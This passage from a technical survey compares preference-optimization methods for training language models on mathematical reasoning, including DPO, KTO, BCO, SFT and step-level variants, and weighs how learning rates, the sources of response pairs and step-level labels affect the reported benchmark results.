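SFT on the corrections alone, with no rejected responses, reached 50.5, a gain of 3.7 points compared with 5.3 for BCO. The unpaired losses added only 1.0 to 1.6 points more than SFT. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore seems to come from having good responses close to what the model already writes.

It also makes the DPO result look odd, since DPO used the same corrections as SFT, plus the mistakes, and finished 3.6 points lower. DPO's scores on both AIME exams and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, equal the untrained model's to the decimal. This could be a coincidence, and DPO clearly did change the model, because its score on Connect Four tripled. Still, DPO might have learned more mathematics with another setting.

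The appendix doesn't resolve this. It gives a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for BCE and BCO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, but none for DPO. It says that the researchers tuned the baselines systematically but doesn't list the values they tried. If DPO also ran at 1 × 10⁻⁶, its learning rate was twice the usual default.

Another appendix compares BCO with DPO plus an imitation term, which Pang and colleagues had found useful on GSM8K. Averaged over the two AIME exams and AMC, the untrained model scored 35.9, DPO with the added term 36.7 and BCO 37.4. These BCO scores match those from a run on 2,000 pairs, fewer than in the main experiment. The difference between the two methods in mathematics is negligible on tests of this size. BCO was further ahead on IFEval (84.1 against 81.5) and Connect Four (26.0 against 21.9).

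Those last two tests measure something other than the skill in the training data. IFEval tests whether the model still follows instructions, and Connect Four tests whether it can find every winning move in 500 positions. All four losses built on the implicit reward, including DPO, did well on both. SFT on the corrections lost 3 points on IFEval and gained only 3 on Connect Four, where DPO gained 21. *Surgical Post-Training* attributes this to the reference model, which limits how much further training raises the probability of a response that has already become more likely. So the advantage in preserving old abilities comes from the implicit reward, which both paired and unpaired losses can use.

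### The pull-up effect

Applying BCE to the corrections only gave the weakest result among these losses, with a mathematics average 1.5 points below the untrained model's. The paper attributes this to the pull-up effect, which arises when training uses only right responses. The training curves do show this effect, as the implicit reward of the original mistakes rose even though this run never trained on them.

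The size of the effect depends on the probabilities of both the responses' shared opening and what follows it. Suppose the model writes the opening of the 17 × 24 calculation half the time, then continues correctly in 60 per cent of those cases and makes the slip in the other 40 per cent. The right response then has a probability of 30 per cent and the wrong one 20 per cent. If training on the right response raises the probability of the opening to 80 per cent and that of the correct continuation to 70 per cent, the right response rises to 56 per cent and the wrong one to 24 per cent.

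The wrong response has become more likely overall, but the model now makes the mistake less often once it reaches the point where the two responses diverge. A rising reward for the rejected response is therefore not enough to show that the mistake itself has become more likely at that point. Researchers would have to measure the probabilities after the shared opening.

The benchmark scores also fit the explanation poorly. SFT on the corrections had the same pull-up effect, according to the paper's curves, and still gained 3.7 points. On the three largest tests, BCE on the corrections alone scored 0.4 points above the untrained model, so the decline comes entirely from AIME and AMC. Training on the mistakes as well improved the BCE result by 6.2 points on the six tests and by 2.9 on the three largest, so rejected responses were useful with this loss, whether or not the pull-up effect was the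 reason.

### Corrected responses against directly sampled ones

*Surgical Post-Training* also varied the data while keeping the BCO loss. In one run, the chosen responses were solutions that Gemini wrote from scratch, instead of corrected versions of Qwen's attempts.

| Chosen responses | Six mathematics tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| 2,000 solutions written by Gemini | 44.1 | 82.6 |
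| 2,000 corrections, ratio up to 0.6 | 49.0 | 84.1 |
| 4,000 corrections, no limit on the ratio | 50.2 | 83.6 |
| 4,000 corrections, ratio up to 0.6 | 52.1 | 84.8 |

With 2,000 pairs, replacing Gemini's own solutions with corrections added 4.9 points, about as much as switching from DPO to BCO did in the main comparison. BCO with Gemini's solutions made the model worse at mathematics, so using an unpaired loss doesn't prevent harm from unsuitable pairs.

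This is likely because the corrections were easier for the model to adopt. The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, on two samples of 1,000 corrections. Perplexity averaged 1.60 for corrections with a change ratio below 0.6 and 1.95 for those above it. But with a stricter limit of 0.5, which left 1,998 pairs, the trained model averaged 35.1 on AIME and AMC, slightly less than without training. A limit of 0.7 left 3,646 pairs and gave 38.3. The best limit remains uncertain because the number of pairs also changed and these tests are small.

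Other checks suggest that the procedure is fairly robust. Replacing Gemini as the editor with an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, still produced gains on AIME, and giving the editor a much simpler instruction made hardly any difference. BCO training also helped the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on all three competition tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the mathematics average from 18.6 to 20.7, while SFT on the corrections reached 19.9. None of these checks included DPO, so the comparison of losses comes from one model.

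The researchers also used the BCO model as the starting point for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 41.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 36.3 for GRPO alone and 28.0 for BCO alone. They didn't also start GRPO from a DPO model, so this result shows that the extra training stage helps, but not that the unpaired loss does.

### DPO ahead again at a low learning rate

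By contrast, Lee and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) that DPO consistently beat KTO in their preliminary tests. They built their pairs from DeepSeek-R1's right and wrong solutions and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both losses.

The shared learning rate may have been too low for KTO to learn much. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving KTO two to ten times DPO's rate, which here means between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. The remark is a good reason to use DPO at that setting, but weak evidence about which loss would do better after tuning.

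At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the upper end of the recommended range, KTO improved the Eurus models and DPO damaged them. Both results are possible if KTO learns too little at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and DPO changes the model too much at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Learning rate | Author of the chosen / rejected response | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all | GPT models / other models | KTO, NCA |
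| Lahlou and colleagues | 8 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, others tuned separately | Reference solution / same text, random digits | DPO |
| *Surgical Post-Training* | 1 × 10⁻⁶ for BCE and BCO, not given for DPO | Gemini's correction / Qwen3-8B | BCE, BCO |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both | DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-R1 | DPO |

The learning rates are not fully comparable because Lahlou and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and usually needs a higher rate than training the whole model.

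Tuning is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the disagreement. The 70-billion-parameter Eurus run collapsed under DPO but not under KTO or NCA at the same learning rate. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues varied β on chat data, DPO could fail badly once the model had moved far from its starting point, while NCA did not. In Mitra and colleagues' experiments at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, one change to the data lowered DPO's GSM8K score by 23.5 points but did not lower KTO's. The unpaired losses may therefore owe much of their reputation to failing less easily, which is useful but does not show that they score higher when both kinds of loss are tuned as well as possible.

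Tuning can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Lahlou and colleagues and *Surgical Post-Training* both report tuning the methods they compared, and they reached opposite conclusions. They also tested different unpaired losses. KTO nearly stops training on a good response whose reward has fallen far below the reference point, while BCE trains on it more strongly. A result against KTO is therefore not a result against BCE or BCO, and none of these four comparisons tested KTO and BCO on the same reasoning pairs.

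Another possible explanation is the source of the pairs. In the Eurus data, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote most of the chosen responses, and one of four other models wrote each rejected one. A model can lower a paired loss on such data partly by learning to recognise the writer's style, which doesn't improve its arithmetic. DPO did better where the two responses had the same author or differed only in their digits. This assumes that Lee and colleagues used the same kind of pairs in their preliminary tests as in their main experiments. However, a model trained with an unpaired loss can learn the same shortcut, and no team has tested whether the shortcut hurts DPO more.

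The starting model also matters. NCA's biggest gain came from a model that had never trained on the chosen responses. Once a model has imitated them, raising their probability further helps less, and the comparison depends more on whether DPO does damage. *Surgical Post-Training* tested Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off, so those results may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens before they answer.

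Developers can test which explanation applies to their own data. Training on the 4,000 corrected pairs took 16 minutes on eight H800 processors. At that speed, a team could train with each of two losses at five learning rates, three times each, and finish all thirty runs in eight hours. The team would need to choose the learning rate on a separate set of problems, because picking the best of several runs on the final test favours whichever loss had more attempts.

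## What makes a pair of responses worth having

In several of the comparisons above, changing the source of the responses moved scores as much as changing the loss did. The quality of the chosen response could explain this, and so could the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The two are hard to separate because a better chosen response also widens the gap.

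### The case for the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's results depend mostly on the quality of the chosen response. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a chat model already trained with SFT. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, then ran DPO on different combinations of tiers. The table shows percentage scores for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test in which a language model compares replies.

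| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

In chat, raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected one from high to worst added 2.9. GSM8K shows no such pattern. Its score dips at the second tier of chosen responses, and all seven mixtures score within 2.2 points of each other, although the paper describes scores rising steadily on every benchmark as the chosen responses improve.

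In this experiment, raising the quality of the chosen responses also widened the gap between them and the rejected ones, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied quality and gap separately. They measured both with the reward model's scores.

| Change in the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, gap stays near 3.5 | +8.7 | +0.7 |
| Better chosen responses, gap stays near 1.4 | +7.1 | +2.8 |
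| Same chosen responses, gap grows from 1.9 to 3.5 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Same chosen responses, gap grows from 1.3 to 4.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters more in chat. In mathematics, only the 2.8-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce, and even the pairs with poor chosen responses and a small gap raised the GSM8K score from 76.8 to 78.0.

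The paper also gives a theoretical argument. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a problem come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The model that minimises the DPO loss then gives response y a probability proportional to

(π_w(y|x) ÷ π_l(y|x))^(1 ÷ β) × π_ref(y|x)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the best model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a model to write responses much better than the chosen ones it trained on.

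They found something similar when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own responses, because raising the probability of some means lowering that of others. With a small β, DPO gives all the rejected responses nearly the same weight, so the downward pushes on them almost cancel, leaving mainly the upward push on the chosen responses. This version of DPO reached 79.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 79.5 for SFT on the same chosen responses. The gradients don't cancel if a verifier first picks out the wrong responses, because those are no longer an average sample of what the model writes.

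### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a pair can improve a model that already writes better responses than the chosen one, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way.

The first test of this used the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

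For a realistic test, they trained the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. Small models wrote all the responses, and in each pair the larger model's response was the chosen one, with no judge or verifier. The table compares the accuracy of the "author" (the model that wrote the chosen responses) with that of the student (the model being trained).

| Pairs | GSM8K, author | GSM8K, student | MATH, author | MATH, student |
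|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 |

Models of up to 72 billion parameters helped generate the original Tülu 3 pairs, and GPT-4o judged them. Training on the cheap Qwen pairs gave scores almost as high on GSM8K and equally high on MATH.

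The MATH results only weakly support the hypothesis, because all three authors were better at MATH than the student. The first row of Qwen results on GSM8K is much stronger evidence, because the student gained 3.8 points, or about 50 problems, even though the author scored almost 10 points below it. Some of this gain may come from format. In the pairs from the two larger Qwen models, Geng and colleagues found cases where the 3B model reasoned step by step and the 1.5B model gave only an answer. Such a pair can teach a student to write out its reasoning without teaching it any arithmetic.

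Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a model can become more accurate than its chosen responses. Suppose 40 per cent of the chosen responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones are right, and the model is right 60 per cent of the time before training. Right responses are then twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, and wrong ones 0.75 times as common. With β = 1, the model's odds of being right rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2 ÷ 0.75 = 4, which is 80 per cent accuracy, twice that of the chosen responses. With β = 0.1, the factor of 2 ÷ 0.75 is raised to the tenth power and accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and the exponent also magnifies every other difference between the two sets, such as the 81 headings, whether or not it is related to quality.

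Geng and colleagues offer their own proof for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that assigns inputs to one of two classes. It raises the probability of labels from one teacher and lowers that of labels from a weaker teacher. On average each update points in the direction

(stronger teacher's weights) − (weaker teacher's weights)

with both sets of weights scaled to length one. The stronger teacher is closer to the truth, so this difference always points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error. If the errors are random and the classifier has many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors and do little harm. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, at least 90 per cent of random teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language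 models learn from overlapping text and may share mistakes, so random errors are a generous assumption.

In the simple setting of the proof, the learner needs labels from a better teacher and a worse one, but the labels don't have to come in pairs. The average update is the difference between two averages, one for each teacher, so its direction would be the same if the teachers labeled different inputs. This follows from the formula, though Geng and colleagues don't discuss it. Pairing removes noise, because inputs on which the teachers agree cancel exactly.

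### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored response quality from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped, but only a little once they were about as good as the student's own.

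This account would resolve much of the conflict between the two papers. If the gaps that Pan and colleagues tested were already past the point where gains level off, widening them further would do nothing, which is what they found on GSM8K. The papers used different quality scales, so this can't be checked directly. In both papers, the chat test was the most sensitive to the source of the pairs. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 15.8 with the weakest Qwen pairs and to 36.1 with the best ones.

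A pair with a positive gap can still make the student worse. This happened when the student was trained to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion one, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. They tested only DPO and SimPO, both paired losses.

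### Weak pairs for a reasoning model

Lee and colleagues applied the idea to Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that already averaged 71.1 per cent on seven mathematics tests. They compared two sources of pairs. The first used DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with verified correct ones preferred to incorrect ones. The second used responses from two small reasoning models, with those of s1-7B preferred to those of s1-3B without checking any answers.

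DPO improved the student model by a similar amount whether the chosen responses came from DeepSeek-R1 or s1-7B. SFT on the chosen responses improved the student when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from s1-7B. s1-7B was a weak teacher on hard problems, scoring 18.5 per cent on AIME 2024 against the student's 61.0, but it was slightly better than the student on GSM8K, at 91.5 against 87.6.

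The team then kept using s1-3B to write the rejected responses but replaced s1-7B with stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B, to write the chosen ones. The judged gap in step coherence, or whether each step follows from the last, grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on the five-point scale. Mathematics scores barely changed, while scores on science and other STEM questions and on LiveCodeBench rose. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap and suggest that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. But only the chosen responses changed, so their quality rose along with the gap. Pan and colleagues would credit that quality, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

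### Right and wrong in every order

Lee and colleagues tested whether right answers matter by running DPO on four kinds of pair, drawn from Nemotron-4B's responses to 3,500 mathematics problems: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised the mathematics average above 71.1. Right over wrong did best with 73.0 and wrong over wrong did worst with 71.9. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer.

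These differences are too small to support that conclusion. The average gives equal weight to seven tests, several of them small, so sampling again from the same two models could by itself shift the difference between their averages by up to about 1 point (one standard error). The gap between the best and worst kinds of pair is about that size, at 1.1 points. Repeating the training could shift it further, but Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs. The four gains also aren't independent, because they are all measured from the same base score. If the base model scored low by chance in its one evaluation, all four gains look larger than they should. Lee and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which favours the trained models if they chose checkpoints using the same tests.

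The gain from reversed pairs is itself a reason for doubt. Reversing a pair makes the first DPO step move the parameters by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction. As long as the changes stay small, if one order improves the model, the other should worsen it by a similar amount. The learning rate here was only 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the changes were probably small. Geng and colleagues saw the expected pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses and those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Preferring its own responses raised its average on eight tests by 0.4 points, and preferring the smaller model's lowered it by 0.7. Those differences are tiny too, but the heading counts moved in opposite directions by a wide margin.

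If both orders help, the gain must come from something that doesn't depend on which response is better, possibly chance, the choice of checkpoint, or a side effect of training on this kind of text. The results from pairs with two right or two wrong responses suggest the same. Lee and colleagues describe no rule for deciding which response in these pairs was the chosen one. If the choice was arbitrary, the chosen responses were no better on average than the rejected ones, so the comparison could teach nothing, yet scores rose. Randomly choosing the preferred response in pairs with one right and one wrong response would have been a useful control. Without it, the experiment shows neither that correctness is unimportant nor that reasoning quality provides the training signal.

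In another experiment, which found a larger effect, they scored 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B responses for reasoning quality and trained on only the pairs with the widest gaps in score. The base model averages 56.4 per cent on the four harder mathematics tests. Training on the full set raised this to 60 per cent, and training on subsets of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that. Training on 1,000 pairs improved the average by up to 2.3 points. Most of the 16,500 pairs were therefore unnecessary, but careful selection may not be the reason, since they did not test 5,000 random pairs. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion for selecting pairs, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a sensible overall strategy, because the two criteria shared 87 per cent of their top 1,000 pairs.

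### Editing one response to make the other

As with the Eurus pairs, a model can lower a paired loss by learning differences in style instead of quality. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to remove such differences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote an answer, and GPT-4 Turbo then edited it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying whatever needed no correction. The edited version became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the model counted two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three, and the edit corrected the number. The edit also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a small edit can introduce differences unrelated to the error.

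For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also answered the same prompts from scratch. The table shows the change in score, in points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a mixed set of difficult questions. Each figure is the best result from 18 checkpoints.

| Training | Edited, June version | Edited, August version | From scratch, June version | From scratch, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +5.1 |
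| DPO | +0.6 | +5.1 | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| KTO, adapted to pairs | +2.2 | +4.7 | −1.2 | +2.3 |
| APO-zero | +7.7 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −4.9 |

APO-zero is one of the researchers' own losses. It equals KTO with a reference point of zero and equal weights, so it scores each response by itself. All three losses that use the rejected response did better with edits on both versions, but SFT did better with answers written from scratch. This fits the explanation, because SFT doesn't train on the rejected response and so can't learn a difference in style in place of one in quality.

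The evidence on reasoning is limited. The June version has only 22 questions from GSM8K and 16 from MATH, so one question changes the score by about 5 points, and on both sets SFT on the answers written from scratch scored higher than APO-zero on the edits. The corrected attempts in *Surgical Post-Training* are better evidence that editing helps in mathematics. Edits may also bring back the near-copy problem that causes displacement, although the two responses in these pairs shared only 43 per cent of their distinct tokens on average.

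D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make a further point that applies to unpaired labels too. Whether a response is "good" depends on the model in training. A response worth eight out of ten is a good example for a model that usually writes sixes and a bad one for a model that usually writes nines. They therefore propose a second loss, APO-down, for chosen responses that are worse than the model's own:

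σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are again the two implicit rewards. It starts by pushing down only the rejected response, then lowers the chosen one as well, but less. On pairs whose chosen responses came mostly from weaker models, APO-down gained 2.7 points on the June version and DPO 1.1, while the adapted KTO lost 1.0. The order was the same on the August version, but all three gained between 4 and 5 points. That is modest evidence that an unpaired loss is a poor match for weak chosen responses, which it pushes up as if they were good.

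### Two wrong answers, or two right ones

A verifier can't record most of the differences that these experiments rely on. Consider four responses to 17 × 24:

| Response | Verifier's label |
|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | good |
| 350 + 58 = 408 (two errors that cancel) | good |
| 340 + 58 = 398 (one slip) | bad |
| 17 × 2 × 4 = 136 (wrong method) | bad |

A pair can rank the slip above the wrong method, or one right response above another. Numerical scores for each response could do this too, so the limitation comes from the right/wrong label, not from unpaired data in general. Giving the two wrong responses different labels would mark 398 as "good".

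Pairs of wrong answers would be most useful on problems that a model never solves, because those problems yield no right-over-wrong pairs. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested whether a model can learn from pairs of wrong answers. Their four tasks were filling in facts, writing biographies, answering commonsense questions and finding the shortest path through a network. In the last task, if the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11.

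The researchers discarded all correct answers and had language models judge which of the remaining ones were less wrong. The judgements agreed with the true ranking up to 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap between the judge's scores was the most promising way to build the data. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs for each method. At best, answers that were still wrong became 9.0 per cent less wrong, and up to 7.0 per cent of answers became correct. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

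These are the best results among several methods, and each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions. They still show that a model can find correct answers after training on no correct ones. Labelling every response "bad" gives it little help in doing this. The evidence for pairing two correct answers is even weaker. Lee and colleagues' pairs, which ranked one correct answer over another, produced a gain that could be due to chance, and the shorter correct solutions in *ChainPrune* made reasoning worse.

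## Pairs and labels for single reasoning steps

Checking only the final answer gives the same label to a response that is wrong from the first line and to one with nine correct steps and one mistake. Training on that label makes all ten steps of the second response less likely. Working out which parts of a response caused its result is called credit assignment.

With enough responses to a problem, labels on whole responses separate good steps from bad ones. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 100 times. In 80 attempts it starts with 17 × 20 = 340, and 60 of those reach the correct answer, 408. In the other 20 it starts with 17 × 20 = 350 and always fails. The correct first step gets 60 good labels and 20 bad ones, while the wrong one gets only bad labels. But if the dataset has only one response to this problem, that response may be one of the 20 failures that started correctly, and training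 then discourages a correct step.

### What a shared opening cancels

Log-probabilities add across steps, so the margin can be split by step. In this example, a right and a wrong response share their first step. The figures are log-ratios after some training.

| Step | Right response | Wrong response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 17 × 4 = 68, or 58 | +0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
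| 340 + 68 = 408, or 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.45. The first step contributes nothing to it, but the third step does, even though its addition, 340 + 58 = 398, is correct. DPO on this pair therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the first step, but it penalizes the error and everything after it.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that credit assignment is weak because wrong solutions may share long correct openings with right ones. In DPO, this problem affects the opening only if the two responses word it differently, as separately sampled responses usually do. If the right response says "17 × 20 = 340" and the wrong one says "20 times 17 makes 340", training encourages the first wording and discourages the second.

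A developer can get two responses that match exactly up to a given step by restarting the model from that point. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this after estimating how much each step matters. To make the estimate, it samples several continuations from each point and counts how many reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed after "17 × 20 = 340" and none succeed after "17 × 4 = 58", the drop shows that the second step contains the error. GPO instead looks for the step with the largest rise in success, then samples a right and a wrong ending from there.

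### Replacing the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, cut the pair down to one step on each side. They built their data as follows:

1. The model solved problems in numbered steps, and the researchers kept the solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person checked the steps in order and stopped at the first error, which became the rejected step.
3. The model continued from the correct steps before the error. If a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen step.

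A right answer can follow a wrong step, so GPT-4 or a person could also filter out chosen steps that are wrong. The loss is the usual DPO loss, with the problem and the correct opening as the prompt. Only the second row of the table above would remain.

Lai and colleagues compared this with DPO on whole responses, using 5,000 training examples for each. The scores are percentages on MATH.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
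|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

On 5,000 test problems, the smaller model's lead over DPO is 40 problems, which could be chance, while the larger model's lead of 80 is less likely to be. Eight models trained on the full 10,000 step pairs gained 1.0 to 3.0 points on MATH and 0 to 1.6 on GSM8K, where most of them already scored around 90.

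The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on chosen steps that GPT-4 had corrected. It scored 55.1, compared with 55.8 when it wrote the chosen steps itself. They attribute the lower score to the low probability the model assigns to GPT-4's wording. But the difference is only 35 problems, and the minimal corrections in *Surgical Post-Training* show that a stronger model's edits can work well.

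### Weighting every step

*Full-Step-DPO* pairs whole responses but gives each step its own weight. The weights come from a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps. *Full-Step-DPO* trains this network by sampling 32 solutions to each problem and giving every step the label of its solution's final answer. This is the crude label from the start of this section, but the network can average it over many attempts. In the 17 × 24 example, it should learn a score of about 0.75 for the sound first step, because 60 of the 80 responses that contain it succeed, and 0 for the wrong one.

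In a chosen response, the weight of step i is

e^(γ × score of step i) ÷ (sum of e^(γ × score) over all steps)

In a rejected response, −γ replaces γ, so low-scoring steps get more weight. The main experiments set γ to 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst step gets at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the weight of the best. If nine steps in a rejected response score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the tenth gets about 15 per cent of the weight, only slightly more than the 10 per cent it would get if all steps were weighted equally.

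The next table gives percentage accuracy for four models after training with each method.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
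| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT, GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT, MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO has the best score in every row, though some of its leads over Step-DPO are well under a point. The two methods also used different data. Full-Step-DPO combined four right and four wrong solutions to each problem into 16 pairs, while Step-DPO used pairs of single steps built with help from GPT-4.

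For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, *Full-Step-DPO* tested the weights that Lai and colleagues had released. The MATH scores were about a point lower than in the original paper, but the gains of 1.0 and 1.2 points were the same. The DPO results were much further apart. Starting from the same Qwen2-7B-SFT, DPO reached 55.0 on MATH in Lai and colleagues' paper but only 20.0 in *Full-Step-DPO*. Lai and colleagues set β to 0.4 for the step-wise runs on this model, while *Full-Step-DPO* used 0.05, which ties the trained model much less closely to the reference model. If the DPO runs used the same values, that could explain the collapse. A large lead over a collapsed DPO run is weak evidence that step-level training helps.

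Part of Full-Step-DPO's gain may come from correcting for length. Its step weights add up to 1 within each response, whereas ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of 1. The paper treats γ = 0 as equivalent to DPO, but even then a step in a ten-step response would get half the weight of a step in a five-step one. The step scores seem to help too, since accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral was best at a middle value of γ.

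### Separate labels for steps and outcomes

*Step-KTO* needs no second response and no second step. A program marks the final answer, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which also sees a reference solution, marks each step as right or wrong. The training loss is the sum of two KTO losses, one for the whole response and one for the steps, each with its own reference point. For a sound step in a failed response, the two losses push in opposite directions. For the slip, both push down. (PIPA's step-level variant also trains on unpaired step labels.)

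The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for up to three rounds, drawing new samples from the current model in each. They limited every method to at most two right and two wrong solutions per problem, so KTO had no advantage from extra labels.

| Training | Rounds | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 53.4 | 35.0 | 3.3 |
| Step-DPO | 1 | 56.8 | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 1 | 58.2 | 35.0 | 10.0 |
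| KTO | 1 | 56.2 | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| Step-KTO | 1 | 59.4 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| KTO | 3 | 60.6 | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Step-KTO | 3 | 63.2 | 47.5 | 16.7 |

After one round, Step-KTO solved 13 more MATH-500 problems and two more AIME problems than Step-DPO, but two fewer AMC problems. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using labels instead of pairs, because Step-KTO's loss also used the outcome labels and Step-DPO's didn't.

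Plain KTO offers a cleaner comparison. After three rounds, training with step labels solved 13 more problems than plain KTO on MATH-500, five more on AMC and no more on AIME. Each difference alone could be due to chance, but two 70-billion-parameter models also did better with step labels on all three tests.

Adding step labels to outcome labels improved the reasoning only slightly. The researchers used another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for faulty steps in solutions with a correct final answer. It found them in 27.3 per cent of such solutions before training, 21.1 per cent after three rounds of KTO, which uses only outcome labels, and 19.9 per cent after three rounds of Step-KTO, which adds step labels.

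### Testing each function of a program

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026) applies this idea to programming with a method called STEP-KTODER. Each step is a function, a named block of code that a program can run by itself. A 32-billion-parameter model split reference solutions into functions and wrote unit tests for each one. The model in training then filled in the function bodies eight times per problem. To label a function, the researchers put it into the reference program so errors elsewhere couldn't affect the result. The dataset's own tests labelled the whole program.

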